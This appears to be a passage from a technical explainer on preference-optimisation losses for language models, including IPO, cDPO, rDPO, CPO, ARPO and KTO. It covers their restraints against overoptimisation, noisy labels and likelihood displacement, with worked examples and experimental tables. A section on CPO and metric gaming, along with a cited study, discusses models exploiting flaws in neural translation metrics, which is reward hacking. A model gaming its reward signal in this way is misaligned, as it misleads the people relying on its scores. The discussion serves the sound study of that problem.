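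*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) relies on the stronger kind of condition. Its guarantee for a variant of DPO includes a coverage factor that takes the worst case over all policies. The paper keeps this factor finite by describing each response with a limited number of features and assuming that the reference policy's responses vary along every direction in the feature space. A response absent from the data then counts as covered if others share its features. This condition is far easier to meet than having every response in the data, but the guarantee also needs the features to capture what makes one response better than another.

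### Four kinds of restraint

Strict pessimism needs an estimate of uncertainty, which most preference objectives never compute. They use simpler restraints instead, and some combine several.

| Restraint | Effect on training | Example | Error it could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite target | The loss on a pair is lowest at a finite margin | IPO, cDPO | Overconfidence from having few labels per pair |
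| Imitation term | An added loss raises the probability of preferred responses | CPO | Drift towards responses outside the data |
| Saturation | An example's push fades when its implicit reward is extreme | KTO | Strong influence from a few wrong labels |
| Stronger penalty | Drift or uncertainty costs more | DPO with a larger β | Inflated rewards where data are sparse |

An imitation term depends on absolute probabilities, which DPO's loss does not measure. In the three-response example, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) had the same DPO loss. Including −log π(y_w|x) adds 0.69 per comparison to the first policy's loss and 6.9 to the second's, so the two losses are no longer equal. The term also trains the model to copy any faults in the preferred responses.

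DPO's gradient already fades on correctly ranked pairs, but it is strongest on misranked pairs, which include many of the wrong labels. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a term σ(−m), where m is the margin. This term lies between 0 and 1, and its gradient fades when m is very positive or very negative. Badly misranked pairs with correct labels also get a weaker gradient, so the model may be slower to correct its mistakes on them.

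Raising β applies the same restraint to every preference pair, whereas a penalty on uncertainty can be more selective. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a pessimistic method that maximises the policy's worst-case improvement across a family of reward models all reasonably consistent with the data. *DPO-PRO* criticises earlier robust versions of DPO as excessively conservative and penalises overconfidence only where the preference signal is weak.

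All four restraints mainly address estimation error. If labellers reward flattery, a finite target or a stronger penalty may limit how flattering the policy becomes, but it also limits the useful changes the policy learns from the same labels. An imitation term may even strengthen the bias by making flattering responses more likely.

### IPO's finite target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO after analysing how DPO handles unanimous labels. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a preference with probability 1 only through an infinite reward gap, so the ideal DPO policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. This can also happen when people disagree but the sample is small. If 80% of people prefer one response, five labels will all favour it about a third of the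 time. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less exposed because the reward model in practice underfits such labels and never reaches an infinite gap.

They treat both methods as cases of a general objective, which is to maximise

E[ Ψ( p(y preferred to y′) ) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ from the distribution that produced the data, and τ plays the role of β. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ) gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the objective, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so the first improvement adds 0.23 and the second only 0.006.

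The optimal policy for IPO's objective has the same form as in DPO's derivation:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( g(y)/τ ),

where g(y) is the probability that y beats a random response from the data distribution. Define the log-ratio gap between two responses as

h = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

This is DPO's margin before multiplication by β. Under the optimal policy, it equals ( g(y_w) − g(y_l) ) / τ.

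Nobody observes g directly, but Azar and colleagues prove that fitting h to individual labels gives the same solution on average. The target is 1/τ if the response listed first won and 0 if it lost. Each comparison enters the loss in both orders, contributing (h − 1/τ)² and (−h)². Their sum is lowest halfway between 0 and 1/τ, so, apart from constants, the loss for the pair becomes

( h − 1/(2τ) )².

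At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 148. If a pair's gap exceeds the target, the loss pushes it back down.

Azar and colleagues showed the effect in a toy experiment with three responses and one comparison for each pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO converged on always giving the first response at every τ they tried. IPO kept the probabilities spread out when τ was large. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, IPO's loss is lowest when the three responses have probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%.

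The same coefficient can produce different amounts of restraint in different implementations. The version that Rafailov and colleagues tested pulls βh towards 1, so its target for h at β = 0.1 is 10 nats rather than 5. The 2024 *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes an IPO loss that averages log-likelihoods over the tokens in each response. If both responses are 100 tokens long, a gap of 5 nats between these averages is a total gap of 500 nats.

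### cDPO's finite target

cDPO treats each label as probably right rather than certain. With an assumed flip rate of ε, its loss for one pair is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

At ε = 0.1, this amounts to nine votes for the recorded winner and one for the loser. Machine learning researchers call this technique label smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it subtracts a constant from DPO's push:

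push = β · ( σ(−m) − ε ).

The cDPO gradient reaches zero when σ(−m) = ε, which gives a target margin of m = log( (1 − ε)/ε ). For ε = 0.1 the margin is log 9, or about 2.2. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives a log-ratio gap of 22 nats, which multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion. Matching IPO's 5-nat target at this β would require an assumed label error rate of 38%.

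The table applies the three losses to the log-ratio gaps from the earlier example about South Africa's president, with β and τ at 0.1 and ε at 10%. The IPO column uses the loss τ(h − 1/(2τ))². A negative push narrows the gap. The learning rate can offset differences in scale between columns, so the important difference is how the push changes down each column.

| Log-ratio gap | DPO push | cDPO push | IPO push |
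|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.4 |
| 30 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −5.0 |

IPO's gradient grows as a pair's margin moves away from the target in either direction. This strongly discourages overshooting, but a wrong label can also produce a large gradient against a policy that ranks the pair correctly. A finite target and saturation can therefore have opposite effects on the same example.

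cDPO's finite target does not follow from the assumption of noisy labels alone. If labels flip at rate ε, the probability of recording a given preference is

(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m).

For ε below one half, this probability keeps rising with m, so the exact likelihood has no finite target. Chowdhury and colleagues obtain the cDPO loss as an upper bound on the negative logarithm of this probability, and the finite target comes from the bound.

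*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works with the exact likelihood. It repeatedly estimates the chance that each label is correct and weights the label accordingly. Suppose labels are 90% reliable overall, but the policy's margin for one pair is −3, so it gives the recorded preference a probability of under 5%. The estimated chance that this label is correct falls to 31%, and training then pushes mainly in the opposite direction. This protects the policy from wrong labels only if its own rankings are already reasonably good.

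### Responses that nobody compared

A finite margin does not stop probability moving to responses outside the data. For the two conflicting comparisons of y1 and y2 in the three-response example, IPO's loss is

( h − 1/(2τ) )² + ( −h − 1/(2τ) )²,

which is lowest at h = 0. With the equal reference probabilities in that example, this again requires only that y1 and y2 be equally likely. The third response can have any probability from zero to almost one. The same holds for cDPO, whose loss also depends only on the gap between y1 and y2.

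The problem remains even when the labels agree. If every labeller prefers y1, IPO at τ = 0.1 requires y1 to be 148 times as likely as y2. A policy can meet this requirement by producing y1 99.3% of the time and y2 0.7%, but also by producing y1 14.8% of the time, y2 0.1% and y3 the remaining 85.1%.

Azar and colleagues present a similar case. They prove that IPO has a unique solution if the data distribution and the reference policy can produce exactly the same responses, and show that it has infinitely many when there are three possible responses and the data distribution never produces one of them. A language model's reference policy gives some probability to every possible string, so any finite dataset omits almost all possible responses.

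One of their toy experiments seems to suggest otherwise. They report that when one response had no comparisons, DPO ignored the reference policy, while τ still controlled how far IPO moved. But the dataset they print contains only one comparison in each direction between the other two responses. Each response has its own parameter in their setup, so neither loss has any gradient on the third, and the reported difference must have another cause. In a real language model all responses share parameters, so training on one pair can change the probability of any other response, which is how DPO moved probability from "No" to "Yes" in the likelihood displacement experiments.

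### Evidence on wrong labels

Random label flips should make a model trained on unlimited data too cautious. If 90% of people prefer one response and 20% of labels then flip at random, the recorded labels favour that response 74% of the time, and DPO would learn a 74% preference. cDPO with ε = 20% would reduce this further, to 64%. In a finite dataset with one label per pair, however, DPO can fit each flipped label as closely as a correct one. A finite target might reduce this overfitting.

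Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO) to correct the bias from noise. With L(m) = −log σ(m), its loss is

[ (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This equals the DPO loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips, so in the example above, rDPO would recover the 90% preference. But rDPO isn't conservative, because its gradient with respect to the margin is always larger in magnitude than DPO's and never approaches zero. The loss on a single pair therefore falls without limit as the margin grows. Their theory also implies that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO does with clean labels, or 25 times as many when 40% of labels are wrong.

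One experiment tested these methods by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied both the original labels and the final score. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. At step 400, DPO on the noisy labels had dipped to 0.72, while cDPO was at 0.82 and IPO at 0.83, so a finite target made training steadier in this experiment but did not improve the final result. The test suits rDPO because the flips were random and uniform, as its loss assumes.

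Label smoothing did help when applied to a separate reward model, raising the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.87. On Anthropic's dialogue data, without added flips, cDPO improved on supervised fine-tuning less than DPO did, with both GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B. But ε = 0.1 was chosen because it worked best for rDPO, so cDPO might have done better at another setting.

In a broader comparison, Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows win rates (%) for two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

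| Model and dataset | Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | DPO | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |
| | IPO | 54.2 | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| | cDPO | 52.2 | 47.4 | 43.0 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| | IPO | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| | cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 |

IPO was very stable with Llama on TL;DR, but this did not generalise. With 40% of labels flipped, IPO and cDPO each beat DPO in three of the six combinations, sometimes by tiny margins. Without added flips, cDPO trailed DPO in five of the six. One of those comparisons, Mistral on UltraFeedback, is less reliable because the DPO score of 90.6 comes from a published model rather than a new run.

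The saturating term did better in the one setting where Liang and colleagues tested it separately. Adding it to DPO for Mistral on UltraFeedback lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2% without added label flips but raised it from 82.7% to 86.3% with 40% of labels flipped. They attribute label smoothing's weakness partly to wrong labels staying in the training data. By their analysis, cDPO's optimum is fully unaffected by noise only at ε = 0.5, where the target margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the labels.

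Cao and colleagues tested label smoothing, without adding artificial noise, on two base models trained with DPO, IPO, CPO and SimPO, which, like CPO, has no reference policy. Length-adjusted win rates rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the rest. For CPO, the rate rose from 26.3% to 28.5% with Mistral and fell from 35.9% to 35.3% with Llama 3. Their own reweighting method raised the rate in all eight cases. These experiments measure performance after training on imperfect labels, but not how quality changes as the policy moves further from the reference, so they are only indirect evidence about overoptimisation.

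A fixed smoothing rate may be too crude when some preferences are much clearer than others. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, calculate the rate that keeps the training gradient closest to its true average. If a fraction q of people prefer one response, the best rate under squared error is 2q(1 − q). This is zero for a unanimous preference, 18% when nine in ten people agree and 50% when opinion is evenly divided. Datasets seldom contain enough labels per pair to estimate q, so their method groups pairs by the model's confidence in its predicted label. It then sets each group's rate from how often those predictions have been wrong.

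## How does CPO work, and what restrains it?

CPO drops DPO's reference policy and adds an imitation term that raises the probability of preferred responses. *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method, questions whether human translations are always good enough to imitate. It uses ALMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Llama 2. KIWI-XXL, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, scored 73% of ALMA's translations into English above the human reference. One human reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" without explaining the abbreviation, while ALMA and GPT-4 both wrote out "Provisional Electoral Council".

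SFT on the better translations would still not teach a model to reject errors. DPO does learn from bad examples, but it requires running a frozen reference model alongside the policy.

### Removing the reference policy

If DPO's reference policy gave every response the same probability, its two log-probabilities would cancel out of the loss, leaving

L_pref = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ).

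This is CPO's preference loss. It needs only one model, which CPO's inventors say halves memory use and forward-pass computation. Developers could keep the reference model and still avoid most of the extra computation by calculating its log-probabilities once before training, since neither the frozen model nor the dataset changes.

CPO's inventors justify the uniform reference with a theorem about π_w, an ideal policy that matches the distribution of preferred translations. When DPO uses π_w as its reference, its loss plus a constant C is never greater than CPO's preference loss. Minimising CPO's preference loss therefore lowers an upper bound on that DPO loss.

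Ordinary DPO uses the starting model as its reference, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The proof also makes an extreme assumption, that π_w(y_w|x) = 1. Probabilities sum to one, so π_w(y_l|x) must then be zero. That makes the DPO loss infinite and C, the average of β log π_w(y_l|x), minus infinity. If π_w(y_l|x) instead approaches zero, the DPO loss plus C approaches −z, where z is the margin in CPO's loss. The theorem then reduces to

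−z ≤ log( 1 + e^(−z) ),

which is true for any number z.

Replacing the real reference model with a uniform one shifts the margin by β times the gap between the real model's log-probabilities for the two translations, and the loss changes by no more than that shift. The shift tends to be small because two translations of a sentence tend to have similar lengths and probabilities. If the real model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −42, the shift at β = 0.1 is only 0.2.

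Chat answers vary much more in length. In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the reference log-probabilities were −40 for the long, correct answer and −5 for the short, wrong one, so the shift is 3.5. DPO starts this pair at a margin of zero, while CPO starts it at −3.5, where its push is almost twice as strong. CPO's push stays above DPO's starting strength until the correct answer is as probable as the wrong one.

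The second half of the derivation adds a constraint, that KL(π_w ‖ π) on the preferred data must stay below a small number ε. The KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from the starting model, whereas this one measures distance from the ideal policy. The inventors turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight of 1. Because they assume that π_w always gives the preferred translation, the KL divergence reduces to −log π(y_w|x), the usual SFT loss. The full loss for one pair is

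L_CPO = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x).

The starting model no longer appears in the formula, so CPO does not penalise the policy for moving away from it. CPO instead keeps the policy close to the preferred responses, whose probability can fall under DPO's loss.

### The balance between the two terms

Suppose the policy gives the preferred translation a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −42, with β = 0.1. The margin is 0.2, and the gradient is

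∇L = −β · σ(−0.2) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ] − ∇log π(y_w|x).

The factor in front of the bracket is 0.1 × 0.450 = 0.045, and the imitation term has a weight of 1. Training therefore pushes the preferred translation up with a weight of 1.045 and the dispreferred one down with a weight of 0.045, so CPO with these weights is close to plain SFT.

The balance changes greatly if the software averages the imitation loss over tokens, as PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function does by default. For a preferred translation of 20 tokens, the imitation weight becomes 0.05, about the same as the preference weight. For a response of 200 tokens, it becomes 0.005, a ninth of the preference weight. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives a default imitation weight of 1.0 and describes the logged loss as a mean, but doesn't specify whether the mean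 is over tokens or whole responses.

Averaging the imitation loss over tokens also weakens its protection against likelihood displacement. The preference loss in the example is 0.598 and cannot go below zero. If the imitation loss is summed over tokens, the total loss can fall only if the preferred translation's log-probability drops by less than 0.598 nats, so the translation keeps at least 55% of its original probability. If the imitation loss is averaged over 20 tokens, the total loss could still fall while the log-probability drops by almost 12 nats, which reduces the probability by a factor of more than 150,000. Across a dataset, these limits apply to the average drop in log-probability, so individual pairs can exceed them.

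In CPO, the coefficient β also sets the strength of the preference term relative to a fixed imitation term. Hugging Face describes a higher β as keeping the policy closer to the reference model, but CPO has no reference model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example increases the preference push from 0.045 to 0.134. The push is stronger at 0.5 than at 0.1 until the gap between the two log-probabilities reaches about 5 nats, and weaker after that.

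In the three-response example, where y1 and y2 each won one comparison and y3 appeared in none, DPO's loss is the same for every policy that makes y1 and y2 equally likely. CPO adds −log π(y1) − log π(y2) to this loss, as the table shows for β = 0.1.

| Policy (y1, y2, y3) | Preference loss | Imitation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.386 | 1.833 | 3.219 |
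| (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) | 1.386 | 13.816 | 15.202 |

With any positive imitation weight, CPO has a single minimum, at (0.5, 0.5, 0). This rules out the policy that almost always gives the unseen answer, y3. But CPO also moves away from the reference policy, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), eliminating y3 although no labeller rejected it. RLHF with equal rewards would have left the reference unchanged. Moving probability onto the preferred responses helps only if those responses are good. Some later proofs give imitation terms a formal role against overoptimisation, but CPO's derivation doesn't.

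The imitation term keeps its full weight until the preferred response has a probability of 1, whereas the preference term saturates. Prolonged training on a small dataset would therefore tend to make the model memorise the data.

### The translation experiments

The main experiments covered translation between English and five other languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. For about 2,000 sentences in each of the ten directions, the researchers collected a human reference, a GPT-4 translation and one by ALMA. They scored all three with KIWI-XXL and a similar metric, XCOMET, then used the translation with the highest average score as the preferred one and the translation with the lowest as the dispreferred one. They also added about 2,000 pairs labelled by people, for a total of about 22,000, but the added pairs made little difference to the results.

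Training changed only 12 million added parameters, 0.1% of the model, and made one pass through the data, or about 170 updates at 128 pairs per batch. A run this short restrains the policy regardless of the loss function.

The table gives average scores on test sets from the WMT translation competitions. BLEU, an older metric, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human reference.

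| Training | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English | BLEU, from English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English | BLEU, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 86.74 | 35.82 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 88.40 | 36.53 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 86.58 | 35.28 |
| DPO with imitation term | 84.74 | 93.53 | – | 82.42 | 89.05 | – |
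| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 89.11 | 35.45 |

In translation from English, CPO raised ALMA's KIWI-XXL score by 3.1 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.6. Human judges would ordinarily agree with a 1.24-point increase on this metric about 80% of the time. By the same metric, CPO also put ALMA ahead of GPT-4, which scored 83.83.

Most of CPO's advantage over DPO came from the imitation term. Adding that term to DPO closed 73% of the KIWI-XXL gap for translation from English and nearly all of it for translation into English. Dropping the reference policy did no harm in these tests and may have helped slightly. Removing either part of CPO's loss lowered the scores, so the preference term mattered too. Using the imitation term alone, which is SFT on the preferred translations, slightly reduced both neural scores for translation from English.

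The large difference between SFT and CPO suggests that the code averages the imitation term over tokens rather than summing it, although it doesn't prove this. In the summed version of the worked example, the imitation term has 22 times the weight of the preference term. With that weighting, CPO should have behaved much more like SFT.

CPO also depends on good negative examples. In one experiment, the dispreferred translations were replaced with copies of the preferred ones in which words had been randomly deleted and swapped. The KIWI-XXL score for translation from English then reached only 83.13. A model that already translates well has little to learn from rejecting scrambled sentences.

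### Did CPO game the metrics?

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were used both to choose the training pairs and to score the trained model. They were therefore proxy reward models, and their higher scores could reflect overoptimisation. BLEU fell by almost five points for translation from English, which gives some cause for concern. The CPO paper argues that human references are often flawed and that BLEU penalises good translations for using different words. COMET-22, a neural metric that also uses the reference, rose from 87.00 to 87.74.

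*Contrastive Preference Optimization* makes three arguments that its gains do not come from metric gaming. The first is that other metrics improved too. When only KIWI-XXL was used to choose the training pairs, the XCOMET score for translation from English rose to 93.97, almost as high as when XCOMET was used (94.09). BLEURT, a neural metric outside the COMET family that includes KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, also rose for translation from English, from 75.02 to 76.04.

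This is weaker evidence than it seems, because neural metrics learn from similar data and can share the same errors. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of using related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, a model wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence from English into Chinese, and a metric was used to pick one. Picking with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Even where the overlap with the human reference did not change, COMET scores rose by almost two points on average. They were also inflated relative to human ratings. Picking with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly but less, so BLEURT is not an independent check on a system tuned with COMET metrics.

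Pombal and colleagues expect a metric to cause less distortion when it influences training than when it picks the final output, though they did not test CPO. In their training experiment, they used metrics to filter the data for a small model. Each version of the model scored higher on the metric used to filter its data, but BLEU usually improved as well. CPO's results for translation from English look more like those from picking outputs, with neural scores rising and BLEU falling.

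In their second defence, CPO's inventors argue that DPO and SFT did not raise the metrics when trained on the same metric-selected data, so CPO's gains could not have come from metric bias alone. The premise is only partly true, because SFT lowered the scores for translation from English but raised XCOMET by 1.7 points for translation into English. The inference is also weak, because one method's failure to raise a proxy score is little evidence about why another method raised it.

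The strongest evidence in CPO's defence comes from human ratings. Four bilingual raters each judged 100 of 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, without knowing which translation came from ALMA before CPO and which from ALMA after it. The average rating was 4.86 out of 6 before CPO and 5.16 after. The raters preferred the CPO version in 37.5% of pairs and the original in 22.2%, and the rest were tied. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, so CPO did improve translation from Chinese into English. However, BLEU fell most sharply for translations from English, which the raters did not judge. They also did not rate versions from partway through CPO training, so their ratings cannot show whether quality had peaked earlier.

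In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the inventors' code and varied the source of the translations. They measured overlap with human references using chrF, which compares strings of characters. The table shows results for translation from English, with pairs selected using XCOMET.

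| Training | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT, original three sources | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, original three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, human reference always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| CPO, ALMA's own translations only | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

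Without the human references, chrF no longer fell, but most of the gain in KIWI-XXL also disappeared. When the human reference was always the preferred translation, CPO made the model worse than before training on all three metrics. The model's output became less like the human references, although the imitation term trained it to reproduce them. SFT on the same preferred translations kept chrF at 50.12, so the preference term must have caused the decline. Perhaps human translations differ from machine translations in so many ways that the model could widen the margin by moving away from its usual way of writing, whether or not the result resembled a human translation.

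Using only ALMA's own translations avoided most of the drop in overlap with human references. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each sentence and paired one that scored above ALMA's usual output with one that scored below it. Results were best when the preferred translation scored about 5% above the usual output and the dispreferred one about 10% below it. Nearly all of the gain in the neural metrics remained and chrF fell by only 0.4 points, so the neural scores can rise without a large drop in overlap. The study collected no human ratings, so part of the remaining gain could come from errors in the metrics.

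Reinforcement learning can exploit such errors more directly because the policy keeps producing new translations for the metric to score. *Mending the Holes* (2026) finds that various failures of MetricX, another neural translation metric, lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. CPO uses a fixed dataset, so the policy has fewer chances to encounter such flaws, but it is still trained to reproduce any that affect which translations are preferred.

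### Over-rejection and ARPO

Haoran Xu, lead author of the CPO paper, later found a problem with CPO while working on a translation model for 50 languages. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) call it over-rejection in *X-ALMA*. The two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred one can also lower the probability of wording they share. The model then drifts from the style of the preferred translations. This resembles the earlier finding that likelihood displacement is worse when the two responses are similar.

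Their remedy, adaptive-rejection preference optimisation (ARPO), weakens the push against the dispreferred translation when the pair is similar. Its loss is

−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − τ · β log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x),

where

τ = min( e^(ηz) − 1, 1 ).

Here z is the absolute difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per token, and the researchers set η = 1.5. If the averages are equal, τ is zero and the dispreferred translation has no effect. Once they differ by about 0.46 nats per token, τ reaches 1 and the loss equals CPO's.

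The earlier pair has log-probabilities of −40 and −42. If each translation has 20 tokens, the averages are −2.0 and −2.1, so z = 0.1 and τ = 0.16. If we treat τ as a constant, the push against the dispreferred translation falls from 0.045 to 0.016. The preference term's push towards the preferred translation rises from 0.045 to 0.097, because scaling down the dispreferred translation's log-probability makes the margin strongly negative. ARPO therefore strengthens imitation as well as weakening rejection.

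The change matters most for words that come before the first difference between the two translations. The upward and downward pushes on these words cancel exactly in CPO's preference term, but in ARPO the upward push is stronger. Because z compares probabilities rather than wording, ARPO would also treat two quite different translations as similar if the model assigned them equal probability.

Xu and colleagues also stopped using metrics to choose the preferred translations, citing the risk of bias when the same metrics evaluate the result. Instead, they used a human reference or GPT-4o's correction of the model's output as the preferred translation, and the output itself as the dispreferred one. The table shows results for translation from English into a group of six languages, including Finnish, Georgian and Korean.

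| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO with imitation term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |

DPO's translations became almost useless, and the imitation term prevented that collapse. SimPO, which, like CPO, has no reference policy, did even worse without an imitation term, with a BLEU score of zero, but reached 23.3 with one. SimPO also differs from CPO in using average log-probabilities and a target margin, but its collapse shows how badly a preference loss can fail when neither a reference policy nor an imitation term constrains the model.

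CPO avoided collapse but did not improve on the SFT model. Its earlier gains may have depended partly on letting the metrics choose the pairs, although the languages, the model and the sources of the translations also changed. In many of the new pairs, the preferred translation was a human reference, and always preferring the reference had harmed CPO in the retest by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

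ARPO scored highest on all three metrics and reversed the fall in BLEU. The higher BLEU score shows that its translations stayed closer to the references, as intended, but not that readers would prefer them. Xu and colleagues describe many of CPO's stylistic changes as accurate and harmless, and attribute the damage to a small number of errors among them.

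## How does KTO work, and what restrains it?

Unlike CPO and DPO, which train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses, each marked good or bad. Chatbot users give this kind of feedback when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually with no second answer to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *KTO* that such labels are so much cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons that having more of them could make up for the weaker signal. Their loss also limits how much any single example can affect the policy.

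### From prospect theory to the loss

The name refers to prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the subjective value of an outcome z relative to a reference point z_ref is

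v = (z − z_ref)^α for a gain, and v = −λ(z_ref − z)^α for a loss.

The median person in their experiments had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. For this person, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 a value of about −129, so betting $100 on a coin toss is unattractive.

KTO applies the same idea to a language model's responses. The outcome is the log-ratio r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is the implicit reward before multiplication by β. The reference point, z0, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Because the exponent α made optimisation difficult, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function σ. They also replaced λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones, both 1 by default. The loss for one response is

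λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z0) ) ] if it is good, and

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z0 − r) ) ] if it is bad.

Suppose one user gave the Ramaphosa answer in the earlier example a thumbs-up and another gave the Zuma answer a thumbs-down. After some training, the answers' log-ratios were +2 and −5. With β = 0.1 and z0 = 0, the good answer has a loss of 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.45 and the bad one a loss of 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38. Both losses started at 0.5, and they stay between 0 and 1 however far the policy moves.

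These limits come from the logistic function rather than from psychology. In Kahneman and Tversky's value function, with α = 0.88, the value of an extra dollar falls by only a third when a gain becomes thirty times larger, and total value has no upper limit, whereas the logistic function levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a value function for gambling almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

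They also argue that several older methods already resemble prospect theory. They define a human-aware loss as one that compares a response's implicit reward with a reference point and passes the difference through a value function that never decreases and flattens out for gains. DPO qualifies, with the rejected response's implicit reward as the reference point and log σ as the value function. PPO's clipped objective and SLiC's margin loss also qualify, but SLiC with an added imitation term does not. By the same reasoning, CPO would not qualify because it includes an imitation term.

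The KTO paper tested whether the category of human-aware losses matters by training seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using two human-aware losses and two others. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Comparing two methods with two others cannot show that resemblance to human psychology caused the difference. A more useful result was that offline PPO, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one, matched DPO on every model except the largest. This suggested that good and bad labels might be enough.

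### Estimating the reference point

Computing z0 exactly would mean sampling new responses from the policy throughout training. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt and averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If four pairs have log-ratios of +6, −2, +5 and +3, z0 is 3. If the log-ratios are −3, +1, −4 and +2, the average is −1, and KTO sets z0 to zero because a KL divergence cannot be negative. Every example in the batch shares the same z0, which the gradient calculation treats as a constant.

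Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched responses because people often chose them for being especially good or bad, so their log-ratios are unusually large. But a mismatched response might be a cake recipe in answer to a question about South African politics. Its log-ratio measures how training has changed the probability of text that the policy would almost never write after that prompt, and this may differ greatly from the change for the policy's usual answers.

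The researchers call z0, the estimate of drift, biased. It can be too low because the policy may learn to make bad responses less likely after any prompt. If the reference policy was already fine-tuned with supervision on the same good responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero. In that case, they suggest fixing z0 at zero, which means KTO no longer measures drift.

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a common implementation, recommends at least four examples per step on each device, because smaller batches give poor estimates of the KL divergence. The implementation also offers a related loss without the KL term. A growing gap between the implicit rewards of good and bad responses is an unsafe test for overoptimisation, although the page describes it as a sign that the model is improving. In the DPO summarisation experiments, training loss, which falls as this gap grows,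 did not predict win rates.

### How the push fades

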